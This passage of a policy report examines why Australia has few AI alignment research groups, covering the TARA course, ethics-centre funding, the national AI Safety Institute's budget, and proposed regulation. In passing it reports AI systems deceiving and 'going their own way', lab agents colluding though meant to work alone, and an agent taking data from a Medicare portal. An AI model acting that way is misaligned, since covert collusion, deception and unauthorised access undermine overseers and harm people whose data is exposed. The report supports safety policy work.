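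Short programmes outside universities partly fill this gap. In 2025 AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a small community organisation, launched the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA). *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, by Gardner-Challis and Castaing, describes its first run, in Sydney and Melbourne. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks, usually writing code in pairs with remote help from a teaching assistant. They used material from ARENA, a five-week full-time course, and spent the last three weeks on a project. Some tried to steer a model by altering its internal activations. One began turning a project into a paper on removing knowledge of bioweapons from language models.

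The Saturday sessions and the average private study add up to about 140 hours, less than a month of full-time work. That is enough time to learn the standard tools but far too little to replace a doctorate. The organisers had to leave out reinforcement learning, although several participants wanted it. They also acknowledge giving participants too little help with what to do after the course.

The first run of TARA cost only A$18,880, little more than half of one student's minimum stipend for a year, or A$899 per participant. The true cost was higher because volunteers and people paid from other grants organised it. Participants estimated, on average, that they would have had only a 42% chance of finishing the same material alone, so the Saturday sessions probably helped many of them to keep going.

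### What the first TARA graduates did next

The organisers aimed to have more than half of the participants in AI safety roles within 12 months. Soon after the course, three had part-time safety roles and one had accepted a place in a research programme. After six months, 29% had won further fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles, according to *Announcing TARA*. According to the latest figure, in *Zac Broeren's quick takes*, nine of the 15 graduates the organisers tracked had a fellowship or a safety role within a year.

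Nine out of 15 is 60%, but this doesn't show that TARA met its target, because some of the nine may have had only a fellowship, which is usually temporary training. If two of them did, the share in roles was seven out of 15, or 47%. The 60% also leaves out the six people who weren't tracked. If none of them found a role or fellowship, the share was nine out of the original 21, or 43%.

TARA's contribution is also hard to judge. Some participants were already software engineers or machine-learning researchers, and people who give up 14 Saturdays are unusually keen to change careers, so some would have found safety work anyway. But nine people is a lot for a field this small, and even if TARA led only three of them into safety work, it did so at very low cost.

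The figures don't show whether the jobs were in Australia or involved research. Zac Broeren, who now manages TARA, studied mathematical physics at Melbourne, took the first course and then won a place in a research programme called SPAR. He is also studying for a master's degree at UNSW. Nelson Gardner-Challis, who helped run the first course, went through LASR Labs, a London research programme, and became technical lead at Arcadia Impact, also in London. Ryan Kidd, who paid for the first run, has a physics doctorate from the University of Queensland and is now co-executive director of MATS.

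### The organisation's only full-time post

The organisation that started TARA had one full-time employee. Until May 2024, Yanni Kyriacos and Chris Leong ran AI Safety Australia and New Zealand in their spare time, spending less than ten hours a week on it between them. A grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund then allowed Kyriacos to work on it full time. Over the next ten months he ran a careers conference for more than 55 people, opened a shared office in Sydney, gave about 45 career-advice calls and set up TARA.

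Shortly before the grant was due to end in May 2025, Kyriacos warned that the organisation would have to rely on volunteers unless it found US$121,070 within two months. That is about A$189,000 at the exchange rate he used, or roughly a quarter of the Sydney grant. Most of it was for his salary of A$150,000, which was slightly less than he had earned at a company three years earlier. He wrote that a lower salary would put him under pressure to return to the private sector.

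By January 2026 Kyriacos was running TARA, and *Announcing TARA* described him as a former leader of the organisation. It is unclear whether the organisation still has a paid post, but TARA has grown. For its second round of 2026, TARA was considering twelve cities across the Asia-Pacific region, only three of them in Australia.

This small organisation was vulnerable for much the same reason as the groups at ANU and Melbourne, since it depended on one person and a short grant. Australian universities could have run a similar course with their own staff and rooms, at negligible cost for most of them, but they would still have needed someone who knew the subject well enough to teach it.

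### Whether people return

Many short courses prepare people for longer fellowships overseas, especially MATS, which has trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. It is unclear how many of them were Australian or where those Australians work now. A student can still study singular learning theory with Murfet, but through MATS, which lists him and his co-mentor Jesse Hoogland in the San Francisco Bay Area.

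The Australian Academy of Science warned in December 2025 that research organisations must offer competitive salaries and opportunities to keep people with AI skills. It gave no figures for how many AI researchers leave Australia or come back. Even good figures for all AI researchers would not separate out the few who work on alignment. The best evidence is individual careers, such as those of the eight people from the ANU and Melbourne groups. Only one of them is known to have a later job in Australia, but eight people are too few to reliably estimate how often researchers return.

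Australia can still benefit from researchers who leave if they later return. Someone who took a chair in Brisbane after five years at Anthropic or the British institute would bring skills and contacts that few people in Australia have. But they would need a suitable job to return to, and at present they would probably have to apply for a post in security or language processing.

### The state of the universities

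Some universities have also been trying to cut staff. In June, Deakin proposed changes under which about 580 people would have to apply for some 430 positions, according to Times Higher Education's *Staff demand Deakin suspend job cuts after shock v-c resignation* (2026). The proposed cuts were mainly to teaching and student support. Deakin had made a A$56 million surplus the year before. ANU abandoned its own restructure. Auditors found that it had approved job cuts without clear evidence that they were necessary or achievable, and the episode did lasting damage to its finances and enrolments.

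Neither restructure can explain why Australia lacked alignment groups. Hutter left ANU years before its restructure, and Deakin's proposals spared most research. But a university short of money or in conflict with its staff is less likely to create a permanent post in a new subject, so ANU's troubles could delay any attempt to rebuild there.

Simon Lucey, director of Adelaide University's machine-learning institute since 2020, stepped down on 7 September this year to lead a new AI venture, according to the university's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026). His departure shows that industry can attract even the leaders of Australia's best-funded AI institutes, although he was not running an alignment group. He is keeping a part-time professorship so he can support his current students and manage his existing grants. The institute has more than 200 researchers, students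 and engineers, and the university is looking for a new director in Australia and overseas.

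## How AI ethics and responsible AI became the main framing

Adelaide's four postdoc positions in responsible AI suggest that a graduate who worries about the effects of AI can find far more Australian jobs and scholarships in that field than in alignment. The ethics programmes may therefore have held alignment back, by drawing funding or university jobs away from alignment researchers or by shaping what governments and funders mean by "safety".

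### How the ethics programmes grew

ANU's programme came before the federal government's principles. In September 2018, four teams of researchers pitched ideas at an event in Canberra, and the university planned to fund only one, according to *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a blog post from the night. The Humanising Machine Intelligence project, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, won. It received more than A$1.5 million a year of ANU's own money for at least three years, according to ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence project launches at ANU*. Lazar wanted AI systems to have "democratically legitimate" values, which Australians would settle through public debate as well as voting.

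Most of the money was probably for staff. The eight advertised academic posts were on three-year contracts, with a possible extension to five. At the salaries the Australian National University offered, plus 17% superannuation, the eight together would have cost A$0.9 million to A$1.2 million a year. The new staff were also to run seminars and workshops and do a little teaching.

The federal government began with a discussion paper in April 2019, written by Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm. CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework* invited the public to comment on whether its principles were right. The paper drew 130 written responses, according to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*. In November the government published eight voluntary principles, covering wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency,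 contestability and accountability. They were guidance for businesses and agencies and came with no funding for research posts. But large companies agreed to try them, and APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles* still includes them among its learning resources for public servants.

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) opened in August 2020 with A$33.4 million from the ARC for seven years. It covers eight universities and aims to make automated decisions "responsible, ethical and inclusive". ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* lists 34 postdocs, 108 PhD students and 1,320 undergraduates who took related coursework that year. The centre spent A$7.7 million in 2025, including A$5.6 million on salaries and only A$67,000 on software, cloud computing and data storage. Its researchers study subjects such as internet access in remote First Nations communities and are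 developing a news-recommendation algorithm with the national broadcaster.

Adelaide's Responsible AI Research Centre followed in 2024. The University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics recently had its funding renewed. In a speech to the centre, Australia's Chief Scientist called the renewal a signal that ethical capabilities are now "part of public and private infrastructure".

### Competition for money

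Ethics and alignment proposals rarely compete for Discovery Projects, because most ethics proposals go to the humanities and social sciences panel and most alignment proposals go to the engineering and computing panel. Members of ADM+S were on nine of the projects the ARC announced in October 2025 (ADM+S, 2025). Most are social research, on subjects such as air quality, free-to-air television and informal sperm donation. Only two look like computing projects. One is on commonsense reasoning, and the other aims to reduce the false statements that language models make when checking news. If the engineering and computing panel had funded two other proposals instead of these, the remaining applicants' chances would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points.

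Centres of Excellence compete more directly across fields. The panels evidently have no fixed shares of the funding, since biology won nothing in 2026, so an ethics centre can take the place of a computing one. The grant to ADM+S would have paid for 46 projects the size of Tongliang Liu's at Sydney.

But alignment could have lost that money only if a team of about twenty investigators had bid for it. When ADM+S was seeking its grant, the only known Australian group close to alignment was Marcus Hutter's, and he left in 2019. If ADM+S had lost, the money would almost certainly have gone to another large, established field. The same is true on a smaller scale at ANU, where the winning team on the pitch night beat three others and included Hutter as a chief investigator.

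Ethics researchers have also raised money that alignment researchers could hardly have won. According to MINT Lab, the research group Lazar founded at ANU, a study of AI in insurance received A$495,000 from the ARC's Linkage scheme, which supports research with outside partners. Insurance Australia Group added A$350,000 and ANU A$100,000. The three-year grant dates from April 2022 (Dela Cruz, 2022, *ADM+S researchers awarded ARC Linkage Grant*). The Gradient Institute, a partner in the project, says the project aims to find the social costs and benefits of AI in insurance and to design remedies, including guidance, regulatory proposals and new algorithms. An insurer has an obvious reason to pay for this and little reason to pay for a theory of how neural networks learn, so only ANU's A$100,000 could easily have gone to alignment.

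A large grant also makes the next one easier to win. By the end of 2025, ADM+S staff had brought in another A$30.6 million of research income, almost as much as the original grant. Alignment researchers have had no such centre to build on, but they probably wouldn't have had one even if ADM+S didn't exist.

### Competition for posts

The evidence on hiring is a little stronger. Alignment theorists could apply for the three computing posts at ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. But ANU expected the people it hired to help design "more ethical" systems and to work actively with people from at least two of the project's disciplines, which ranged from philosophy to economics. This would have given a selection panel some reason to prefer a specialist in fair decisions to someone who proved theorems about corrupted rewards.

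Hiring an alignment theorist for any one of those posts could have mattered a great deal, because that person could have supervised students after Hutter left. But only the list of applicants could show whether ANU turned such a person away. The posts also existed because of the ethics project, so without it ANU might have hired nobody.

ADM+S is big enough that it would matter if it drew even a small share of its researchers away from alignment. It had 142 postdocs and PhD students in 2025. If one in twenty would otherwise have worked on alignment, that would be about seven people, enough to staff two small groups.

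The true share is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Much of the centre's work is in law, media and social research, and its computing specialists often have long-standing research subjects. In 2025 its members at RMIT won two international competitions for systems that look up documents before answering a question. RMIT and Melbourne have collaborated in that field, information retrieval, for more than 25 years, so the centre probably didn't draw those researchers away from alignment.

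Students are easier to divert from alignment than established staff. A computing graduate interested in the risks of AI could do a doctorate at ADM+S alongside more than a hundred other students, on a higher ARC stipend than a Discovery Project pays. ADM+S has probably attracted a few such students, but most had no Australian alignment group to join instead.

### What "safety" means in policy and grant calls

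*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes safety in a way that could include alignment. Under its fifth principle, AI systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose", which is close to a definition of alignment. Its notes on the second principle also warn against deception and against a gap between a system's "disclosed purpose and true action".

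The practical advice is that organisations with an existing product should monitor and test it, manage any problems and make clear who is responsible. They can do this only if they can tell whether the system is working as intended, which is a hard research problem for advanced models. The principles did not describe that problem or offer funding to work on it.

Some grant calls were less open. In 2023 Humanising Machine Intelligence and the Australian National University's School of Computing offered seed grants for computing research with "explicit considerations" for its adoption in society, according to ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant*. A proposal to study how structure forms inside a neural network would have fitted the call poorly. But these were small grants at one university, and they began four years after Hutter left.

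Lazar has argued for changing what safety research covers. In 2023, he and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. AI companies were then investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of AI.

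Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the argument that an AI system's risks depend on the larger social systems it belongs to. For example, a model might do exactly what its developer intends and still harm people who had no say in those intentions. Technical alignment would not help them. Technical work is still necessary, though, because a public body that sets good goals for an AI system needs some way to make the system pursue them.

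Critics worry that a wide definition of AI safety hides differences between problems. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, of the American investment firm Founders Fund, objects to putting the survival of civilisation under the same heading as the diversity of people in AI-generated images. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, makes a more practical argument about Australia's institute in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* He points to its British counterpart, which concentrates on capabilities that help malicious users and on loss of control over advanced systems.

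Australia gave its AI Safety Institute a wide remit that covers both "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to the people an AI system affects. ABC News (2026) reported that the institute has A$29.9 million over four years for both, or about A$7.5 million a year. Toby Walsh of UNSW told ABC News that with so little money the institute would have to choose its focus carefully. Its first head, Kate Conroy, is a philosopher who has worked on responsible AI for the air force and the Queensland government.

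The institute, though led by an ethics specialist, is already working on alignment with CSIRO. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defines AI safety science as the study of how to "measure, understand and shape" the behaviour of AI systems, as well as their effects. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has also issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. In November the government proposed a safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. All of this came too late to affect the groups at ANU and Melbourne.

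### The case for putting present harms first

Many Australian ethics researchers chose their subject because they think it matters more than technical alignment. In May 2023 Tim Miller, then co-director of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to rank AI with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. He argued that those dangers already exist, while a superintelligent system that forms its own goals and destroys humanity is speculative. The harms of present systems fall mostly on poorer people and people of colour. Miller also thought that AI companies had a commercial reason to exaggerate their technology's power.

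Robodebt is the best Australian example in the case for a responsible AI framing. This unlawful government scheme used a simple algorithm to claim debts from welfare recipients, and it did great harm after officials removed people from the decision-making. The algorithm did roughly what its designers wanted, so better alignment techniques would not have prevented the harm, though legal advice, human review and a working appeals process might have.

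Simon Goldstein, then at the Australian Catholic University, had signed the statement Miller was criticising. He replied that the main difference between AI and the other dangers was that AI was completely unregulated. He wanted regulators to monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking computers, deceiving users, changing people's beliefs and making complex plans.

Five Australian experts had the same disagreement in October 2025, when they were asked about extinction risk for *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three answered no and two answered yes. Five chosen contributors are too few to represent the profession, but they gave clear reasons.

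| Expert | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell, Queensland University of Technology | No | The risk lies in people's choices about how to build and use AI |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley, CSIRO | No | People write, fund and govern AI, so any threat is a human one |
| Simon Coghlan, University of Melbourne | No | Language models lack reliable understanding, and speculation distracts from present harms |
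| Niusha Shafiabady, Australian Catholic University | Yes | Growing general abilities make large-scale misuse likelier and can erode human control |
| Seyedali Mirjalili, Torrens University | Yes | Military use could reduce human control and start an arms race |

Snoswell and Shafiabady disagree partly about the technology. Snoswell called current systems "stochastic parrots" that imitate intelligence by predicting patterns, while Shafiabady thought they were rapidly gaining general abilities. Coghlan accepted that a breakthrough might overcome the models' limits, but didn't think anyone should assume it would.

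The doubts about capability now look weaker. Weatherall reports that in July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told a forum in Sydney that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". The Gradient Institute describes agents inside frontier laboratories that found each other and began working together, though each was meant to work alone. A system can behave in these ways whether or not it understands anything in the human sense.

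Someone who expects AI to become very powerful can still think that Australia should first protect people already being harmed, such as welfare recipients and the victims of deepfakes, especially if foreign companies will do most of the alignment research anyway. Snoswell's point about human choices is also compatible with that expectation, but it is a weak reason to neglect alignment, because the people who choose how to train a model may not be able to predict how it will behave.

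Concern about catastrophe does not lead only to technical research either. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland reported in June on a survey in which experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Their top priorities were cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressure among developers and governance failure, and the last two are problems of institutions. (The survey's threshold for catastrophe was also well below extinction, since financial losses of more than US$100 billion were enough.)

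Not all ethicists play down the larger risks. When the government published its National AI Plan in December 2025, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney, called for safety to "lead, not follow". Her colleague Armin Chitizadeh complained that the plan gave too little priority to reducing risk (University of Sydney, 2025). The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, compares loss of control over AI with climate change and argues that the world is barely taking the AI risk seriously.

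### Ethics researchers who took up safety

Lazar moved towards safety. He launched the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at ANU in April 2022. In November 2023 the lab co-hosted a two-day meeting in California that brought together safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The two groups had a history of conflict over priorities, but *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what they want from AI.

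The ethics lab then won US$480,000 (about A$707,000 at the 2025–26 exchange rate) from the Survival and Flourishing DAF, a charitable fund that takes advice from its donors. The grant was nearly as large as Liu's at Sydney and was for sociotechnical AI safety, which is very close to alignment. In *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research*, Stone defines this work as combining other disciplines with technical research on the direct risks from AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision.

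One of the lab's projects is close to alignment research. It studies "normative competence", the ability to recognise the moral and practical reasons that apply to an action and act on them. A common test gives a model a moral question and checks whether its verdict is right, but a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason and go wrong when the details change. Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Lazar therefore proposed assessing the quality of the reasoning as well. Alignment researchers who study test awareness face a similar problem.

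The lab would still fail the strict test for a technical alignment group. Excluding visitors, eleven of its thirteen members list philosophy among their fields, and the lab also works on democracy and the governance of AI agents. But it can lead people into technical work. In November 2025, one of its doctoral students, Iman Ferestade, won a place at MATS with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as mentor.

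Ethics and alignment researchers have also organised events together. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor and chief investigator at ADM+S, helped organise the first Australian AI Safety Forum in 2024. Her fellow organisers were Daniel Murfet, Liam Carroll, Tiberio Caetano, Alexander Saeri and Sadler (Gradient Institute, 2024). Hutter and Lazar both spoke. Money from the University of Sydney and Open Philanthropy paid for the event, according to *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024).

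The Gradient Institute, which had worked on ethics, accountability and transparency, made a similar move into technical safety research. In November 2023 it received a donation for a doctoral student to spend three months studying the misuse of language models, according to Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023). It now employs Carroll, from the Melbourne group, and works with the national institute to study the risks of interacting AI agents.

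The MINT Lab, however, moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States in January 2025, according to its website. Lazar seems to have left ANU more gradually. The lab held a retreat at ANU's coastal campus in May 2025, and his philosophy colleagues arranged a farewell for him only on 11 June 2026, after 15 years at the university, according to emails in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th* (Pearson, 2026). Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar* gives his address as Washington and describes the ANU professorship as an earlier post, although the lab's website still lists it as current.

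Lazar's move overseas counts against the claim that the ethics framing held alignment back. If that framing were the main obstacle, an ethics lab should have been easier to keep in Australia. His lab had money from the ARC, industry and a large American grant, and the Australian government favoured his subject, but he still left, as Hutter had.

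## Proposals for building capacity in Australia

The Australian AI Safety Institute did not exist when Hutter and Murfet left their universities. It now has an ongoing budget, technical staff and agreements with frontier AI companies. Several current proposals would enlarge it or add to its work, but they would ease the shortage of alignment groups only if they helped someone start and sustain a group at a university.

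### What the institute does

Campaigners and professional bodies asked for an AI safety institute before the government agreed to one. Australians for AI Safety (2024) called in an open letter for Australia to join global work on AI systems that might match or surpass people. The MP Kate Chaney argued for an institute in a discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. The technology and engineering academy, ATSE (2025), recommended one in a report with the consultancy Kearney, a week before the government announced the institute on 25 November 2025.

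The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The minister, Ayres (2025), said its tasks were to carry out technical assessments, work with other countries on AI safety, and publish research. The department says the institute also helps regulators respond to harms and monitors how Australians use AI. Australia has tested AI systems jointly with other countries, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

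The institute was meant to work on loss of control from the beginning. Its early job advertisements, which the technology commentary site hey.paris quotes, list "loss-of-control scenarios" beside weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations. Its work with CSIRO on alignment and with the Gradient Institute on interacting agents fits that purpose. Agents that each behave well in a test may behave differently once they can communicate, so testing them one at a time could miss problems. But neither partner is a university, so they can't enrol doctoral students.

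CSIRO's finances are uncertain too. The government gave it an extra A$121 million in 2025–26 and A$112 million in 2026–27 to maintain its research capability and plan changes to its property, but has not yet committed any extra funding after that. If CSIRO has to make cuts in 2027, its alignment work will be one of many projects at risk.

According to AAP's *AI on a budget*, independent senator David Pocock asked why the government hadn't publicly announced that it had appointed Kate Conroy to head the institute. The department says the institute has in-house technical specialists. If each employee cost A$225,000, about the cost of a UNSW senior lecturer with on-costs, the institute's ongoing budget would pay for 35 people and leave no money for other expenses.

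Little of the institute's money seems to reach universities. The budget describes a capability "within government", and the department describes "conducting, supporting and participating in research", but neither mentions a grant scheme for academics. The institute sponsors the Australian AI Safety Forum and uses Australian researchers' expertise in joint tests. Its part in the UK-led Alignment Project could be worth more to an alignment group, but Australians have to compete for that money with researchers from other countries. An academic who works with the institute may gain contacts, data or a co-author, but will still need other funding to hire a postdoc.

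### How the budget compares

The institute will receive A$29.8 million over four years, according to the Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the Senate the same total. News reports and commentary have incorrectly put the funding at A$29.4 million or A$29.9 million. The second figure is more common, probably because the rounded yearly amounts of A$3.6 million, A$10.5 million, A$7.8 million and A$8.0 million add up to A$29.9 million. From 2029–30 the institute will get A$7.9 million a year with no end date, so its funding is more secure than that of any group that depends on Discovery Projects.

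AAP puts the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year. The ADM+S Centre puts Canada's at around A$50 million over five years and Singapore's at A$11 million a year. The table shows each institute's annual budget per head of population.

| Country | Budget | Average per year | Residents | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 million | A$0.28 |
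| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 41 million | A$0.24 |
| UK | A$120 million a year | A$120 million | 69 million | A$1.74 |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million | 6 million | A$1.83 |

The foreign figures are rounded conversions, and the British one is the least certain. The ADM+S Centre reports that the 2025 spending review allocated about A$460 million to Britain's institute. Spread over four years, that is A$115 million a year, close to AAP's figure, but over three years it would be A$153 million a year, or A$2.22 per resident.

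Britain spends between six and eight times as much per resident as Australia, depending on which figure is right. Canada spends slightly less than Australia, yet its institute's research programme pays for safety projects at universities, so a government institute can support academics on a small budget. If Australia's institute set aside a tenth of its ongoing budget for universities, the A$790,000 a year would fund three grants the size of Tongliang Liu's at a time. If the grant holders worked mainly on alignment, their three groups would roughly make up the shortfall against similar countries.

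### What potential recruits said

In late 2025 Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals in AI safety and policy what would attract them to the institute and what would put them off. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), 67.9% said strong international connections would help attract them or people like them. Ninety per cent called an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half said they wouldn't take a job there if the institute had less than A$10 million a year.

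The institute's average annual budget is below that threshold. This financial year's budget of A$10.5 million is slightly above it, but funding falls by about a quarter next July. The extra money this year may be meant for one-off setup costs. If the institute spends it on permanent staff instead, it will not have enough to pay them all a year later.

The survey is weak evidence of what recruits would actually do. Cyber Daily's account doesn't explain how Good Ancestors found the 139 people, so they may not represent the field. Good Ancestors also had a stake in the answers. It had asked the Treasury for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), and its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. Respondents who wanted a bigger institute had a reason to say that a small one would put them off, and saying so didn't commit them to anything.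 Even if they all meant it, as many as 69 of the 139 would still consider a job at an institute with less than A$10 million, about twice as many people as the ongoing budget could employ. The published percentages don't show whether the best candidates are among them.

The answers about the institute's mission are easier to trust, because respondents had less to gain from exaggerating. When asked whether it should concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, or on broader harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, 58.2% chose both, 30.6% chose only catastrophic risks and 11.2% chose only broader harms. So nearly nine in ten wanted the institute to cover catastrophic risks, and about seven in ten wanted it to cover broader harms. People who work on safety and policy in Australia seem less divided over this than the public arguments between ethicists and alignment researchers suggest.

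Sadler's own group, Australians for AI Safety, welcomed the institute as a "great start" in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and a focused mission. Such a focus is hard to reconcile with the survey's most popular answer, because an institute with perhaps 35 staff that covers everything from biased hiring software to loss of control will have only a few people on each subject.

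### A larger budget for the institute

Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues that the institute is badly underfunded. It notes that the British institute gets sixteen times as much money and says that AI companies therefore give the British early access to new models. For instance, the British institute was able to test Anthropic's Mythos, but the Australian one was not.

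The multiple is right for total spending, but money is probably only part of the reason Britain's institute gets early access to models. It started two years before Australia's was announced, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. According to hey.paris, it had over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A company has more reason to share an unreleased model with testers who can find faults in it. Australia could eventually buy that expertise, but not within a single budget year. Its institute has signed agreements with frontier companies on its present budget, and these might lead to early access.

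Matching Britain's spending per resident would cost about A$47 million a year, roughly A$39 million more than the ongoing budget, or A$195 million more over five years. The industry department found A$147.6 million in savings over a similar period by cutting industry and science programmes, and the government has already redirected that money. A budget of A$100 million a year would be more than twice Britain's per resident and nearly a tenth of what the ARC spends on all subjects.

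Good Ancestors makes an economic case for spending on safety. It estimates that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. It argues that an institute would speed up adoption by addressing the public's worries, and expects it to help Australian companies sell tools for checking AI systems. ATSE estimates a benefit of up to A$235 billion over a decade, an average of A$23.5 billion a year, which is about half the low end of Good Ancestors' range for 2030. Even on ATSE's figure, the institute's cost of A$47 million a year is 0.2% of the expected benefit, so it could pay for itself by bringing adoption forward slightly.

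The economic case is a reasonable argument for testing the products that Australians use, but a weaker one for alignment research, because a certificate may reassure a bank's customers long before anyone understands how goals form inside a model. A treasury that accepted this case could spend the whole funding increase on product testing and advice to business.

A larger institute would remove one cause of the scarcity, the lack of Australian jobs for alignment specialists, and might reduce another, the lack of access to frontier models. It would do much less to increase university funding unless some of the extra money was distributed as grants. A tenth of A$47 million would pay for nineteen grants the size of the Sydney grant at once, but Australia would struggle to find nineteen people able to lead them. Funding would therefore have to increase as the field grew, perhaps over ten years.

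Australia can build some of this capacity cheaply by using existing tools. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a free set of tools for testing AI models that now includes over 100 ready-made tests. An Australian institute or university group can use Inspect instead of paying to develop its own tools, and spend the money on questions that existing tests don't cover.

The commentary on hey.paris focuses more on what the budget buys than on its size. It argues that Australia must choose between a research organisation and a "policy shop", and should find a speciality. Most models reach Australia after their release overseas, so testing them then does more to document risks than to prevent them. One possible speciality is assessing how imported models behave in Australian conditions, such as with regional accents and Indigenous names. This work would be useful to Australians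 and feasible for a small institute, but it is very different from alignment theory.

The same commentary recommends that Parliament establish the institute in law. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute and redirected it from its original mission towards competitiveness. Legislation would cost little and would make it harder for a future Australian minister to do the same. Academics considering a five-year project built around the institute would have reason to welcome this, though the law might not protect the institute's budget from cuts.

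### Reserved computing capacity

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence finished its inquiry in November 2026 and made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The most relevant recommendation to researchers is that Australia reserve some computing capacity for domestic use. The committee also supports training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that train them, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

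Reserving a hundred H200 GPUs for a year would cost A$13.1 million at the rental price of about A$15 per GPU per hour, which is more than the institute's budget for this year. If the government made reserving them a condition of approval for data centres, the owners would presumably bear much of that cost, but they might then pass it on to other customers or build elsewhere.

Reserved capacity would help a group that wanted to study the internals of the largest open-weight models, and it would become more valuable if the government failed to replace Setonix after 2028. It would do little to relieve the present shortage of groups, because a lack of compute explains little of it. "Domestic use" is also broad enough to include banks, government agencies and start-ups, all of which could outbid a university. A fixed academic share, allocated on merit as time on the national facilities is now,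 would be much more certain to benefit researchers.

The conditions the government sets on frontier training could matter more than the GPUs. A company that trained a large model in Australia would need land, electricity and government approval, and the federal government could ask for research access in return. An Australian group might then study copies of the model saved during training, which few academics can do. But this depends on a company choosing to train in Australia and on ministers putting research access ahead of other demands, such as jobs or cheaper services.

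### Higher stipends for PhD students

This year's national research review proposed A$50,000 stipends in six priority fields, which is the proposal most directly aimed at students. Raising ten alignment students from the government minimum to that level would cost about A$157,000 a year. The higher stipends could also remove the financial advantage of joining a quantum centre, if alignment and quantum research both counted as technology. The whole scheme would cost far more because it would cover thousands of students in other subjects.

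Ten students would need five supervisors if each supervisor took two, and Australia doesn't have five senior academics whose main subject is alignment. A higher stipend would therefore be most useful to students willing to work under someone in a neighbouring field. It might keep a few talented graduates in the country for three or four years, but they would then face the same job market as before.

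ATSE has asked for investment in talent and infrastructure as part of a wider AI strategy, which could include academic posts. Neither higher stipends nor reserved GPUs would pay for the senior person a group forms around. At UNSW's rates, a senior lecturer costs roughly A$210,000 to A$240,000 a year with on-costs. That is less than the yearly value of the Sydney grant, and less than 3% of what the institute would spend each year if it matched the spending per resident of Britain's institute.

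### A regulator that needs alignment expertise

According to ABC News, the government had just moved away from plans for a central AI regulator when it announced the institute. It changed its mind after an OpenAI agent took information from a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and the company waited until September to tell the government. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, now plans a regulator that would use financial penalties to enforce standards on every frontier company operating in Australia.

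Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the company's intentions. The reporting duty would give alignment research an official use in Australia for the first time. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether a company had found the cause of an incident and whether its fix would work on the next model. Companies would need staff with the same skills, though most of these people would probably be in San Francisco or London.

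Steady demand for alignment researchers from a new regulator would give students a reason to study alignment and universities a reason to teach it. Cybersecurity is a rough precedent, since banks and government agencies hire its graduates every year and Australian universities advertise lectureships in it. The effect on universities would be slow because Parliament would first have to legislate, and a regulator in a hurry may prefer to hire lawyers and auditors, who are much easier to find.

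### Whether the institute would draw staff from universities

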